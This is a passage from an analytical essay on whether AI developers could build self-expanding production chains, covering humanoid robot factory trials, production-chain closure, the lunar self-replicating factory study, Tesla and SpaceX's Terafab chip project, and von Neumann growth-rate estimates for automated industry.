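| Kuavo: loading bearing parts | Routine, few hours | 35–40 seconds (a person takes 15) | Above 98% | City News Service |
| AGIBOT G2: loading tablets into testers | In production | 19–20 seconds | Above 99.9% | AGIBOT |
| Figure 02: placing sheet metal | Finished pilot | 84 seconds required | Not published | Figure |
| Xiaomi: loading nuts | Trial | 76 seconds, in March | 98%, in July | Robotics and Automation News; TechNode |
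| Xiaomi: sorting panels | Trial | Not published | 90%, in July | TechNode |
| Siemens trial: moving containers | Trial | 60 an hour | Above 90% | Verdict |
| Aitu: separating fabric | Trial | Not published | 97% | Xinhua |

Tesla makes humanoids in larger numbers than most companies but has published little about their work. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, relays a report by The Information that output reached several hundred a week in August. Tesla uses most of them for testing and data collection, and the ones in its factories do specific programmed tasks in supervised areas. UBTech was unusually frank about productivity, telling the Financial Times in January 2026 that its Walker S2 was 30–50% as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks such as stacking boxes.

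Even a 98% success rate is far too low for unmanned operation. On a 76-second cycle, a robot makes about 380 attempts in an eight-hour shift and fails seven or eight times. One technician could look after several such robots, but the factory would still need the technician. Longer jobs fail more often because errors accumulate. If a product takes 100 steps and a robot gets each one right 99% of the time, only 37% of the products come out without a mistake. At 99.9% per step, 90% do. People notice when something has slipped and try again, and a robot that could reliably do the same would not need to get every step right the first time.

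### Hands, wear and control

Walking and navigation are maturing, but Xinhua describes grasping, turning and assembling objects as the harder problem. A robot stretches slippery fabric if it squeezes too hard and drops it if it squeezes too little. The nuts at Xiaomi have internal grooves that must line up, and a magnetic pin pulls them out of position. The Kuavo robots couldn't hold the bearings steadily when they arrived at ZhaoFeng and needed about 15,000 practice grasps. Oil, reflections and changing light cause errors that are rare in a laboratory.

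A robot hand also has to fit many small motors, gears and sensors into very little space and withstand constant use. A robot that closed its fingers once every 20 seconds, around the clock, would do so about 1.6 million times a year. Lambert reports that Tesla's robot hands are fragile and that its suppliers struggle to maintain quality at higher volumes. When Figure's robot worked at BMW, its forearm failed more often than any other part because it combined tightly packed components, complicated movement and heat. A hand that lasted 2,000 hours would need replacing after 12 weeks of continuous work, so factories would have to meet the demand for replacement hands before the number of robots could grow.

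Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that robots are limited by control rather than hardware. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. Operators have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons have operated through robots. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers on a cable with no sense of touch. Binder thinks an AI that could do every remote job would have the skills to control robots. It would not need to imitate hands at every workstation, because a robotic arm can carry a drill directly instead of gripping one made for people.

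Recent results mostly support Binder on skill. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's humanoids fully completed 56% of household tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9% for a model that had not trained on the company's data about human behaviour. Better training produced this large improvement without a new robot hand. But a 56% completion rate would be useless on an assembly line, and the tasks were chores like folding towels.

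His historical examples are weaker evidence about reliability. An amputee with a split hook still has a human shoulder and can feel the cable pull. A remote manipulator shows that a machine can do a skilled job with a patient operator when cost hardly matters, but a growing production chain needs machines that can repeat the job a million times at low cost. Good control would help somewhat, since a robot that grips gently wears out more slowly, but it wouldn't fix a supplier's badly made gears.

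Robot companies could largely settle whether control or hardware is the main problem by having skilled people operate the robots remotely at the same workstations and publishing their speed and error rate. The main problem would be control if the remote operators did nearly as well as people using their own hands, and hardware if they were as slow and clumsy as the AI.

A shortage of training data currently limits robot control. A general-purpose model for robots needs tens of millions of hours of practice on real machines, according to City News Service, and only about 500,000 hours are available worldwide. A training centre in the Chinese city of Cixi, with 40 robots, expects to add about 90 hours a day, or 33,000 a year. Tesla plans an "Optimus Academy" where 10,000–20,000 robots would practise many different tasks, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots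 teach themselves*. If each robot practised for 2,000 hours a year, the academy would produce 20–40 million hours annually. The shortage could therefore end within a year or two of Tesla filling the academy, provided the robots' hands last and the tasks are varied enough.

Slow robots could still be worth buying. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. If it worked at 40% of human speed, like Kuavo, it would need 15 weeks. Aitu estimates that its own fabric robot takes about 18 months to pay for itself. This is probably closer to what a buyer can expect today, since the six-week figure assumes a robot that can do the whole job without help.

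For premise 2, the evidence suggests that robots will take over many loading, sorting and carrying jobs within a few years. Assembly with flexible parts and repairs to unfamiliar machines look further off. Lou Lingtong, who runs Aitu, told Xinhua that he expects robots to prove themselves at individual tasks until 2028 and to start working together on several tasks at larger scale between 2028 and 2030. According to City News Service, humanoids are at least eight years away from doing technical car work such as wiring, welding and painting. That delay matters mainly for wiring, which people still do by hand, because ordinary robotic arms already weld and paint most cars.

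### People directed by AI

AI could also raise output by directing human workers before robots are good enough. In their Forethought note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate a roughly tenfold gain by multiplying factors of 2, 3 and 2 and rounding down. Each factor looks optimistic.

Davidson and Hadshar base the first factor, a doubling of each worker's output, on studies in which a firm's best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and on American labourers' pay, which ranges from $13 to $26 an hour. Some of that difference in pay reflects where people live. AI could teach an average worker some of what the best ones know, but it can't give them the same strength or years of practice. On a line that moves at a fixed speed, a faster worker mostly waits longer for the next part. The best-known field evidence is from office work, where Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and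 Lindsey Raymond found that AI suggestions helped customer service agents resolve about 15% more problems an hour, with large gains for beginners and almost none for the most experienced. Advice alone would not double every worker's output, but AI has improved enormously since that study, so a factor of 1.3 seems a reasonable guess for manual work.

The second factor assumes that all firms could match the best ones, which are about three times as productive as the average. The size of this gap depends on how you measure it. In 2004, the economist Chad Syverson compared American factories in the same industry and found that one at the 90th percentile of productivity made almost twice as much as one at the 10th percentile with the same labour, machines and materials. If the typical factory is about halfway between them in ratio terms, matching the one at the 90th percentile would multiply its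 output by about 1.4. Gaps in output per worker are larger, but partly because the best firms own more machines, which AI advice can't supply. Top firms also employ better workers, so multiplying this factor by the first one counts some of the gain twice.

An experiment in India measured this more directly. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues arranged for consultants to improve the management of textile factories, which had been storing yarn in disorder and repairing machines only after they broke. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year. An AI that watched every machine all day could presumably do better than a few months of consulting, for much less money. But the gain in India was far from threefold, even though the factories were badly run and had many easy improvements to make.

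The third factor is a larger manual workforce, and rich countries easily have enough people for it. Roughly 60% of employed Americans have managerial, professional, sales or office jobs, and just over 20% work in production, transport, construction or repair. The first group includes nurses and teachers whom AI wouldn't free, but if a third of the group moved to manual work, the number of manual workers would double. But the new workers would need machines to work with. In the textbook model where labour contributes 60% of output, doubling labour without adding machines multiplies output by 2^0.6, or about 1.5. Night shifts would help at factories that now close in the evening, but fabs and steelworks already run around the clock.

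If more productive workers raised output by a factor of 1.3, better-run firms by 1.4 and additional workers by 1.5, the combined increase would be a factor of about 2.7. Even if Davidson and Hadshar are right about all three gains, the shortage of machines would reduce the total. Doubling both the number of workers and their productivity would quadruple labour, which would raise output by a factor of 4^0.6, or 2.3. Multiplying by three for better-run firms gives about seven. A threefold increase seems more likely than a tenfold one, at least until factories have had time to buy more equipment.

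Still, a smaller gain might be enough to get robot production going. At Denain and Rivière's figure of 10 million humanoids a year, it would take at most 160,000 people to build and run the factories that make the finished robots. The suppliers of reducers and motors would need more, but human labour overall looks much less scarce than the parts. Binder expects factories to hire more people at first, because investors would bid for anyone who could help build robots and machines. Those people could also do the jobs robot hands still can't, such as routing cables and fixing jammed machines, while robots did the loading and carrying.

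## How much of its own chain a developer would need

How much of the production chain a single developer would have to own depends mainly on closure, the share of its inputs that a chain can make for itself. Robot makers that run short of reducers can make their own, buy more or build fewer robots. Producers face the same choice for every other input in the chain. Premise 3 is that the factories can together make or buy all of these inputs.

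Closure is different from vertical integration, where one company owns many steps of the chain, and from automation, where machines do the work without people. The world economy has complete closure because it makes all its own machines, but it has millions of owners and billions of workers. FANUC's robot line has hardly any workers, but its closure is low. A company that owned fabs, packaging plants and data centres would be vertically integrated, but it would have low closure if it bought all the machines inside them.

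### The lunar factory

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a lunar factory, designed by a NASA study group in 1980, that might build copies of itself. A rocket would land a 100-ton "seed". Its robots would melt the ground into paving slabs, put up a roof of solar cells and dig up lunar soil for a chemical plant. Other machines would turn the extracted materials into parts and the parts into more machines. After a year of setup, the seed would make 100 tons of its own components annually, enough for one copy. Nobody has built it, and Freitas and Zachary (1981), who describe the same design, call its numbers crude estimates.

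The group asked whether the factory could supply its own matter, energy and information. Under this scheme, a factory that makes every part but takes instructions from people on Earth has only partial closure. Freitas and Zachary add that people could live in the factory and help it reproduce, so a chain doesn't have to be automatic to copy itself.

The factory also faces three tests for each part: whether it can make the part at all, make enough of it, and make it fast enough. A laboratory that took five years to polish one EUV mirror would pass only the first.

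Adding a missing item to a factory's output can require other items that it can't make. To make ball bearings, for example, it needs a grinding machine, which may contain parts that are also missing. If each missing item requires *m* further missing items on average, the full list is 1 + *m* + *m*² + ... = 1 / (1 − *m*) times as long as the original one. The list doubles if *m* is 0.5 and becomes ten times as long if *m* is 0.9. If *m* is 1 or more, it never ends. But *m* should fall as the list grows, because a factory that already makes motors, pumps and steel frames can make most of the next machine's parts. The list must end, since the world economy makes all its own machines, but the NASA group didn't know how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

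The group did calculate how much lunar soil the factory would need. For each chemical element, the kilograms of soil per kilogram of finished machine are

*R* = *O* / (*E* × *I*)

where *O* is the element's share of the machine, *I* is its share of the soil, and *E* is the share that the chemical plant recovers, which the group took to be 93%. Lunar soil is 6.8% aluminium, so a machine that is one-fifth aluminium needs about 3 kilograms of soil per kilogram. But the soil contains only 14 parts per million of copper. If the machine is 1% copper, it needs about 750 kilograms. Importing the copper would avoid nearly all of this digging and still leave closure at 99%.

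The group's own results follow the same pattern. A factory that used 84 elements in the proportions American industry uses needed at most 14 kilograms of lunar soil per kilogram of product to reach 90% closure, but 2,984 kilograms to reach 100%. A simpler design with 18 elements needed 45 kilograms for full closure. The group concluded that making 90–95% of the factory on the Moon and importing the rest might well be cheaper.

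This figure supports premise 3 less than it appears to, because it covers only chemical elements. A factory can extract all the silicon it needs and still be unable to make a chip. For finished goods, the group cited earlier studies that put closure at 90–96% for space factories that did not copy themselves. The remainder was "vitamin parts", light items that are hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. These parts matter more in an AI production chain, because chips are its main product and making them requires precision instruments.

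The percentages are also shares of weight, which made sense for a factory that depended on rockets. The mirrors in an EUV machine are a tiny part of a fab's weight, but the machine can't print anything without them. For a chain on Earth, how quickly someone can make more mirrors matters more than how much they weigh.

### What happens when a chain must import 5%

If a chain imports a share *s* of each new unit, it can build at most its available imports divided by *s*. When *s* is 5%, the cap is 20 times the imports. Suppose each 100-ton lunar seed needs 5 tons of imported parts, and rockets can bring 50 tons a year, enough for ten new seeds. If every seed makes one copy annually, the number of seeds grows from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16. The next doubling would require 16 new seeds, but there are parts for only ten, so the total then grows by ten a year, to 26, 36 and 46. Storing unused parts from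 the early years would delay the slowdown by a year or two.

Even this steady growth eventually stops. If a tenth of the machinery wears out every year, replacements for 100 seeds use up all 50 tons of imports. If the rockets instead brought 20% more each year, the number of seeds would grow by 20% a year in the long run, however fast the factory could copy itself.

Raising closure from 95% to 99% would cut the imports per seed to 1 ton and raise the cap from 20 to 100 times the imports. That allows a little over two more doublings before the limit takes effect. Closure below 100% postpones the limit but does not remove it. Low closure barely helps, because at 50% the chain can build only twice as much as it imports, and at 10%, only 1.1 times as much.

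### Buying what others can supply

On Earth, a developer can sell some of its chain's output to buy what the chain can't make. Suppose a second chip complex costs $100 billion, and the first produces $100 billion of goods in the time it takes to build the second. If the first complex can make all but $5 billion of what the second needs, the developer can sell $5 billion of chips to buy the rest, and growth doesn't slow down. If the purchased machines tripled in price, the second complex would cost $110 billion, so the same output would build 9% less. At ten times the original price, it would build 31% less.

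So a developer whose chain has high closure can tolerate very expensive imports, as long as the higher price leads suppliers to make more and the developer can sell its chips without driving their price down. If the suppliers can't expand, the developer can only outbid other customers. A developer that bought a tenth of the world's EUV machines could increase its purchases at most tenfold, or a little over three doublings. After that, its purchases could grow only as fast as ASML's output.

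A developer therefore needs to own only the steps that others can't or won't supply fast enough. Owning a step helps more when suppliers are unwilling to expand than when they are unable to. TSMC holds back because it doubts that all its customers will succeed, so a developer certain of its own needs could build more fabs than TSMC would. But buying Zeiss would not by itself speed up mirror polishing, because the new owner would still have to train people, build workshops or find a better method.

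A developer can often pay a supplier to expand instead of owning that part of the chain. Customers have reportedly offered to fund new lines at SK Hynix. In 2012, Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to buy a combined 23% of the lithography company ASML and put about €1.4 billion into its research, partly to speed up EUV lithography. Chipmakers didn't begin mass production with EUV until 2019. The money may have brought that date forward, but the remaining problems still took years to solve.

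### Terafab's aims and budget

Terafab, which Tesla and SpaceX announced in March 2026, is the most ambitious current attempt to bring chipmaking in-house. Elon Musk, who runs both companies, said that the chip industry would not expand as fast as he wanted. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk unveils $20 billion ‘TeraFab’ chip project* reports his estimate that the world's annual output of AI chips drew about 20 gigawatts of power, 2% of what his companies would eventually need. He wanted enough chips each year to draw 100–200 gigawatts on Earth, including in cars and Optimus robots, and about a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) in data centres on solar-powered satellites.

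The project's research fab is under construction at Tesla's Austin factory, and its main complex will be in Grimes County, northwest of Houston. The companies plan to spend $16.8 billion on the complex's first phase, which should use Intel's newest process, 14A, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape*. In May 2026 SpaceX filed an application with the county that put the investment at $55 billion and possibly as much as $119 billion, according to Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026). A separate filing in June, which describes plans to use natural gas generators for power and a nearby reservoir for water, caused outrage at a public hearing. Tesla and SpaceX have not agreed how to divide the cost, according to Mynet's *Elon Musk, Terafab için tarih verdi* (2026), though they are discussing a merger.

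Terafab has told equipment makers that it wants to process a million wafers a month after 2032, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032*. About 300,000 would be for logic chips and 700,000 for memory. The memory figure matches Samsung's entire estimated capacity for DRAM, the ordinary kind of computer memory. Terafab has not disclosed a process for making memory or named a partner that could provide one.

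The budget doesn't match these aims. Analysts cited in Jacobs estimate that a leading-edge logic fab costs $30–45 billion for every 100,000 wafers a month of capacity. At that price, the first phase's budget would cover 37,000–56,000 wafers a month. Capacity for 300,000 logic wafers a month would cost $90–135 billion, which could use up Terafab's whole $119 billion and leave nothing for memory.

Even a million wafers a month would probably fall well short of a terawatt of chips a year. One wafer holds enough logic dies for about 30 chips like Nvidia's B300, each of which uses up to 1.4 kilowatts. If nearly all the chips worked, 300,000 wafers a month would yield about 150 gigawatts of chips a year, or about a seventh of a terawatt. That is within Musk's range for use on Earth and several times the industry's output when he announced the project.

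### Terafab's schedule

In October 2026 Musk told investors that Terafab aimed for volume production by the third quarter of 2028, but he put "big error bars" on the date. He also hoped for a working test chip from the Austin research fab in May or June 2027, according to The Standard's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says*, a Reuters report. The chip would contain SRAM, a simple memory circuit that chipmakers often use to test a new process.

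Outside estimates are much later. SemiAnalysis expects the research building, started in April 2026, to take 15 months to build and six more to equip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Terafab will reportedly receive its first ASML EUV tool in mid-2027*. The first wafers would then start around the beginning of 2028. For the main complex, DonanımHaber's *Elon Musk’ın dev çip fabrikası için kritik geri sayım başladı* gives industry estimates of 20 months for construction and 17 months for equipment, with volume production in the 2030s. Excavation had begun by September 2026, so if the equipment went in after construction finished, the first phase would be ready in about October 2029.

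Builders can overlap the two stages, and Tesla has built car plants very quickly. But C.C. Wei says a new fab takes three to five years in total, which would also put full output between 2029 and 2031. Late 2028 is more believable for the first few wafers than for volume production, especially since neither company has ever run a fab.

### A faster cycle of tests

Musk's main technical argument for one large complex is that engineers could make a chip, test it, change the mask and try again without sending anything to another site. Terafab's goal is to shorten this cycle from 6–9 months to a few weeks, according to 聯合新聞網's *馬斯克晶圓雄心！傳Terafab向ASML提出採購100台EUV、價值400億美元*, which relays a report by The Information.

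Putting everything in one place won't achieve this by itself, because shipping takes only days, while a wafer's trip through a fab takes around three months. Much of that time is waiting. If waiting accounts for two-thirds of it, a research line with machines always free could finish a test wafer in a month. Very expensive equipment would then stand idle for much of the day, whereas a production fab makes money by keeping its machines busy. For AI-run research, that might be worth the expense. A process that needs 20 rounds of testing would take 20 months to develop instead of five years. At least in the early years, this could be a larger benefit of owning a fab than the chips it sells.

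### What Terafab would still buy

Terafab will depend on outside suppliers for nearly all its machines. The Standard names ASML, Applied Materials and KLA. Terafab's buyers have also visited Japanese toolmakers and asked some of them to deliver within months. According to 聯合新聞網, Terafab's team told ASML that Terafab might need up to 100 EUV machines between 2027 and 2030, for about $40 billion.

One hundred EUV machines is roughly the right number for a million wafers a month. An EUV machine averaging 170 wafers an hour can do about 124,000 exposures a month. If each logic wafer needs 25 EUV exposures and each memory wafer needs five, Terafab would need about 90 machines. If ASML expands as planned until 2028 and then holds output steady, an order for 100 would take almost a quarter of the machines it makes in those four years.

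ASML had included little of this demand in its internal forecasts because people there considered the plans too ambitious. Its first delivery to Terafab has also slipped. One machine due at the end of 2026 may arrive in early 2027, while Tom's Hardware's sources expect the first in mid-2027. Either way, the machine could sit unused until the research fab is ready, but accepting it early still makes sense if the alternative is rejoining a long queue.

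Terafab also needs a manufacturing process and people who can run it. Intel is sharing information about its 14A process and helping to choose equipment, and Tesla may have Intel make its next chip if Terafab is late. Talks with TSMC have produced no agreement. TSMC insists on running any fab it takes part in, but Musk wants his own companies to run Terafab. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, told Business Insider that experienced fab engineers are hard to find.

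In the meantime, Musk's companies are buying more chips from others. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* describes plans for a training cluster with 440,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips and a total of 13 gigawatts of AI computing by the end of 2027.

Terafab is therefore an example of vertical integration with low closure. Machines account for most of the cost of a fab, and Terafab has announced no plan to make them, so it can grow only about as fast as its toolmakers can supply them. Optimus robots could eventually increase closure somewhat by doing construction work. If a large fab takes 40 million hours of labour to build, 5,000 robots working 8,000 hours a year at human speed could supply that labour in a year. But they would have to fit pipes and pull cables, and Musk expects problems with the robots' hands to last until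 the end of 2027.

### What other developers own

| Company | Chips | Data centres and power | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Designs TPUs | Owns data centres; agreed in December 2025 to buy Intersect, which develops power plants and data centres | Makes AI models that control other companies' robots |
| Amazon | Designs Trainium | Owns data centres; buys nuclear power on long contracts | Makes its own warehouse robots and has used more than a million |
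| OpenAI | Designed Jalapeño with Broadcom | Mostly rents; partners build sites for it | Has a robotics research team |
| Anthropic | Wants to design its own | Mostly rents; announced $50 billion of data centres with the firm Fluidstack in November 2025 | No known production |
| Tesla and SpaceX | Design their own; building Terafab | SpaceX owns the Colossus sites and generates some of their power | Tesla makes Optimus |

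These companies mostly own the two ends of the chip supply chain, design and data centres. None of them makes its own wafers, memory or chipmaking equipment yet. A company that designs its own chip avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin and can fit the chip to its models, but it still has to wait for the same limited capacity at TSMC and the three memory makers.

Amazon has by far the most robots, but most of them move shelves and packages around flat warehouse floors and couldn't wire a server. Its experience making and maintaining them in large numbers would still be useful in a robot factory. In January 2026, OpenAI invited American manufacturers to propose making parts for data centres, consumer devices and robots, so it seems to want suppliers more than factories of its own.

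SpaceX already sells output to pay for inputs. *SpaceX* (Heffernan 2026), an enthusiastic article on an investment site, reports that the company rents all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month and will receive $920 million a month from Google for about 110,000 GPUs. Together, the two deals would bring in about $26 billion a year, more than the budget for Terafab's first phase. Much of that money must cover the cost of the chips and electricity, and the Google lease can end on 90 days' notice after an initial period. Still, a developer can raise a lot of money by renting spare computing power to competitors. Those competitors can also use it to catch up, and the section "Whether one developer could pull ahead" compares the two effects.

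### A plausible order for bringing steps in-house

No developer has published a plan for taking over the chain step by step, so the order below is inferred from how long each step takes to build, how scarce its product is and how much specialised knowledge it requires.

Developers already design chips and build data centres, so those come first. Power plants follow, because a site without a grid connection needs one. Robots are a reasonable next step, since a developer can build or convert a robot factory in months, make reducers and motors without clean rooms, and use the robots on later construction projects. Chip packaging and testing would come after that, because their equipment is easier to obtain than lithography machines.

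Fabs are harder, and a developer would probably start with a licensed process, as Terafab hopes to do with Intel's. A developer that can find a partner could make memory before logic, because memory is currently in shorter supply. It would make chipmaking equipment last, leaving EUV machines until the end. Mines and chemical plants might never be worth owning. A fab needs so little of some materials, such as the quartz for crucibles, that a developer could store several years' supply for less than it would cost to open a mine.

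The weakness of this order is that the easy steps mostly don't produce the things in short supply. A developer could own every data centre and robot factory in the country and still spend years waiting for memory and EUV machines. It would therefore have to start on the hard steps early, even though it would finish them last. It could order machines before the building is ready, fund a supplier's expansion, or look for a substitute technology. Musk has shown interest in free-electron lasers, which produce light by sending fast electrons past rows of magnets and could replace the tin droplets ASML uses. These lasers would still need the same kind of mirrors and an equally precise machine around them, and the first phase of Terafab will use ASML's ordinary system.

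Capable AI might make it less attractive to build the hard steps from scratch. Zeiss has decades of experience with mirrors, and a developer would have millions of AI researchers and perhaps a growing supply of robots. The developer could provide researchers and robots to Zeiss in exchange for a fixed share of the extra mirrors, and make similar agreements with TRUMPF and ASML. This would probably raise output sooner than building a rival mirror factory, because the work could start with machines and methods that already work. The developer would not own these suppliers, so it would depend on their willingness to keep selling to it.

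## How fast a closed production chain could double

A completely closed chain would not have to wait for outside toolmakers, as Terafab must, but its machines would still need time to build more machines. Premise 4 is that they could do so quickly. The best available estimate is that a fully automated version of today's industry could double its output in about a year, though this depends heavily on how long new factories take to build. Today's economy would first need several years to turn into such a chain.

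### Input-output tables and the von Neumann growth rate

An *input-output table* records what every industry buys from every other industry, such as how many dollars of aluminium go into each dollar of aircraft. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and according to Binder, his projection was within a couple of percentage points. Companion tables list the machines and buildings that each industry owns and how fast they wear out.

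These figures are enough to work out how fast an economy could grow if it used all its output to expand. Suppose an economy has only steelworks and machine shops, and both use the same kind of machine. In a steelworks, a machine makes 10 tons of steel a year. In a machine shop, it makes one new machine a year from 5 tons of steel. A tenth of all machines wear out each year, and none needs an operator.

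If the economy has 30 machines, the best split is 10 in steelworks and 20 in machine shops. The steelworks then make 100 tons a year, just enough for the shops to make 20 machines. Three machines wear out each year, so the total rises by 17, or 57%. If new machines start work as soon as they are ready, the economy grows at a continuous rate of 0.57 a year and doubles in 0.69 / 0.57 = 1.2 years. With an even split, the steelworks make 150 tons, but the shops can use only 75 to make 15 machines. After three wear out, the gain is 12 machines, and the growth rate falls to 12 / 30 = 0.4.

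The *von Neumann growth rate* is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output, so here it is 0.57. With hundreds of industries, a computer looks for the mix of outputs *x* that allows the largest *g* in

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

where *Ax* is the materials that the industries use up, *Dx* is replacements for worn-out capital, and *gBx* is new capital. In the example, making one machine a year takes 1.5 machines: one in a shop and half of one in a steelworks. The output must cover both wear and growth, so 1 = (0.1 + *g*) × 1.5, which again gives *g* = 0.57.

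John von Neumann, whose self-reproducing machine appeared earlier, also worked out this theory. In *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945), he described an economy where industries make goods "in the first place from each other", often in circles, as in this chain, where steel goes into the machines that make steel. The model contains only processes that turn some goods into others and, as Peskin points out in *Notes on Economic Growth and Price Equilibrium* (2019), doesn't distinguish producers from consumers. Von Neumann assumed that labour could expand without limit, which was unrealistic for an economy of people but would be reasonable for one that manufactures its workers.

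Real economies grow far more slowly because they can't do that. They don't have enough workers to run the extra machines, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of their investment replaces things that have worn out. Robots would remove this limit, but building them would slow growth. If every machine needed a robot, and each robot took a tenth as much steel and shop time to make as the machine, growth would fall from 0.57 to 0.51.

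### Estimates for American industry

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) applies this method to 398 American industries, using tables from 2017, the latest detailed set. Binder assumes every industry keeps its 2017 methods, except that robots and data centres replace the workers. In his main estimate, a $30,000 robot working around the clock does the physical work of about four full-time employees. The computing power to replace one worker costs about $3,300. That is roughly a quarter of the $12,500 calculated in the chip factories section, mostly because Binder counts the chips' peak speed at lower precision.

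| How much factories run | Growth rate if labour were free | With robots and computing | If those cost ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 0.61 a year | 0.56 (doubles in 1.2 years) | 0.33 (2.1 years) |
| At full capacity in existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 (0.97 years) | 0.42 (1.7 years) |
| Around the clock, with normal stops | 0.85 | 0.79 (0.88 years) | 0.46 (1.5 years) |
| Every hour of the week | 1.38 | 1.26 (0.55 years) | 0.69 (1.0 years) |

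Binder expects automated factories to fall between the last two rows, because robots could service machines faster than people do but hot equipment would still have to cool. Tables for other rich countries show similar rates.

In Binder's figures, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computing reduces growth by more than 40% in every row. The figures therefore don't support his statement, in a shorter article for general readers, that even such an increase wouldn't change the growth rate significantly. Binder uses Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power. If the true value were at the top of Carlsmith's range, which is 100 times higher than the central estimate, computing hardware would cost about $330,000 per worker, and the doubling time would probably be several years.

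In the fastest-growing economy, machinery would make up 17% of output, up from 1% today, and construction nearly 20%, up from 5%. Robot factories would account for only 1.4% of output and data centres for 0.5%, because most of the effort would go into making the other machines and buildings.

Binder then deducts for costlier ore and fuel, which reduce the rate from 0.79 to 0.70 with factories running around the clock, and for construction delays, which reduce it to 0.59. If people also consume as much as a standard economic model predicts, the rate falls to 0.32, a doubling time of 2.2 years. With that consumption included and factories running every hour of the week, the rate is 0.57, a doubling time of 1.2 years.

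The deduction for consumption is the hardest to predict. If two equal countries could each grow at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, one that did so would be 5 times its original size after two years, while one that reinvested half would be 2.2 times its original size. Governments afraid of their rivals might therefore reinvest nearly everything, but voters who had just become much richer might prefer to spend more of the money.

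### What 2017 dollars can hide

The 2017 tables predate mass production with EUV lithography by two years. Binder fills the data centres with modern AI servers at modern prices, but models their production using the machines and materials of the 2017 chip industry. The capital data are also coarser than the rest, and divide industry into only about 70 groups. A chip fab is therefore assigned the same value of equipment per dollar of output as a plant that assembles electronic instruments, which probably understates what a fab needs.

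The tables also measure most things in dollars. Binder argues that the categories are narrow enough for dollars to closely track physical quantities such as tons of steel and kilowatt-hours. This is convincing for steel, since a dollar buys much the same steel from any mill. But the tables put EUV machines in the same category as other chipmaking machines, so the calculation can expand EUV production as easily as production of etching tools, ignoring the time Zeiss needs to polish the mirrors. The calculation also treats the United States as a closed economy that makes everything by American methods, including goods it has never made. Some prices create the opposite error by overstating the physical inputs a product needs. Much of the price of an Nvidia server is profit, which takes no steel or electricity to make.

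Mistakes about chips may not matter much for the economy as a whole, because chips would be a small part of its capital at Binder's computing costs. They matter more for an AI developer, whose production chain exists mainly to make chips. A shortage of EUV machines would barely affect steel or truck output, but it could leave the developer with very little use for the steel and trucks.

Moorhouse interviewed Binder about the series in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026). Vasco Grilo reposted the interview and commented that Binder had shown that an industrial explosion was possible but had said very little about how likely it was. His comment is fair, since the calculation assumes premises 2 and 3, but premise 4 doesn't require more than that.

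### Why delays matter more when growth is fast

Today, waiting two years for a factory to be built costs its owner a little interest. In an economy that doubles every year, the same materials could have become four times as much capital in that time if used elsewhere.

To see how much this slows growth, suppose that each year an economy can make new capital equal to *a* times what it already has, after replacing whatever wears out. Without delays, it grows at the rate *a*. Now suppose that new capital starts work *T* years after the economy makes it. The factories that open today come from the output of *T* years ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of e^(−*gT*). The growth rate must therefore satisfy

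*g* = *a* × e^(−*gT*)

The rate is on both sides because faster growth makes the earlier economy smaller compared with today's, so its investments add less. Trying values of *g* until the two sides match gives these rates:

| | No delay | *T* = 0.5 years | *T* = 1 year | *T* = 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| *a* = 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.54 |

Without delays, doubling *a* doubles the growth rate. With a two-year delay, doubling *a* from 0.8 to 1.6 raises the growth rate only from 0.38 to 0.54, which shortens the doubling time from 1.8 years to 1.3. Even a tenfold increase in *a*, to 8, would raise the growth rate only to about 1.0. When delays are long, better factories therefore help much less, and growing much faster requires building them sooner.

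The simple formula agrees well with the full calculation. With a half-year delay for both buildings and equipment, *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives 0.58, compared with 0.59 here.

*T* is shorter than the time needed to build a factory, because builders use materials throughout the project. If they use them at a steady rate, the average wait is half the construction time. Binder's main estimate has an average wait of six months for buildings and one month for equipment, which implies that a typical building takes a year. That is at the fast end of the one to two years that most factories take today, though Tesla's Shanghai plant was quicker.

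A leading-edge fab takes three to five years to build and bring to full output, so the average wait is about two years. If every part of the production chain were as slow as a fab, the chain would double in a little under two years. If only the fabs were that slow, the rest of the chain could grow faster, but its owner would have to start many more fabs in advance, as the section on chip factories explained.

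### Better methods, some of them old

The 2017 methods suit an economy with expensive workers and cheap loans. An automated economy would have cheap labour and would lose a lot by tying up capital, so other methods would suit it better. Binder expects switching methods to speed up growth considerably. His central estimate is a continuous growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months, for an economy that can choose freely among methods that are in use today or were common in the past.

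The change he trusts most is cutting spending on things that only people need. A mining company without workers needs no offices, lunches, payroll department or cabs on its trucks. With shorter construction delays, removing these costs raises the rate from 0.68 to 0.88.

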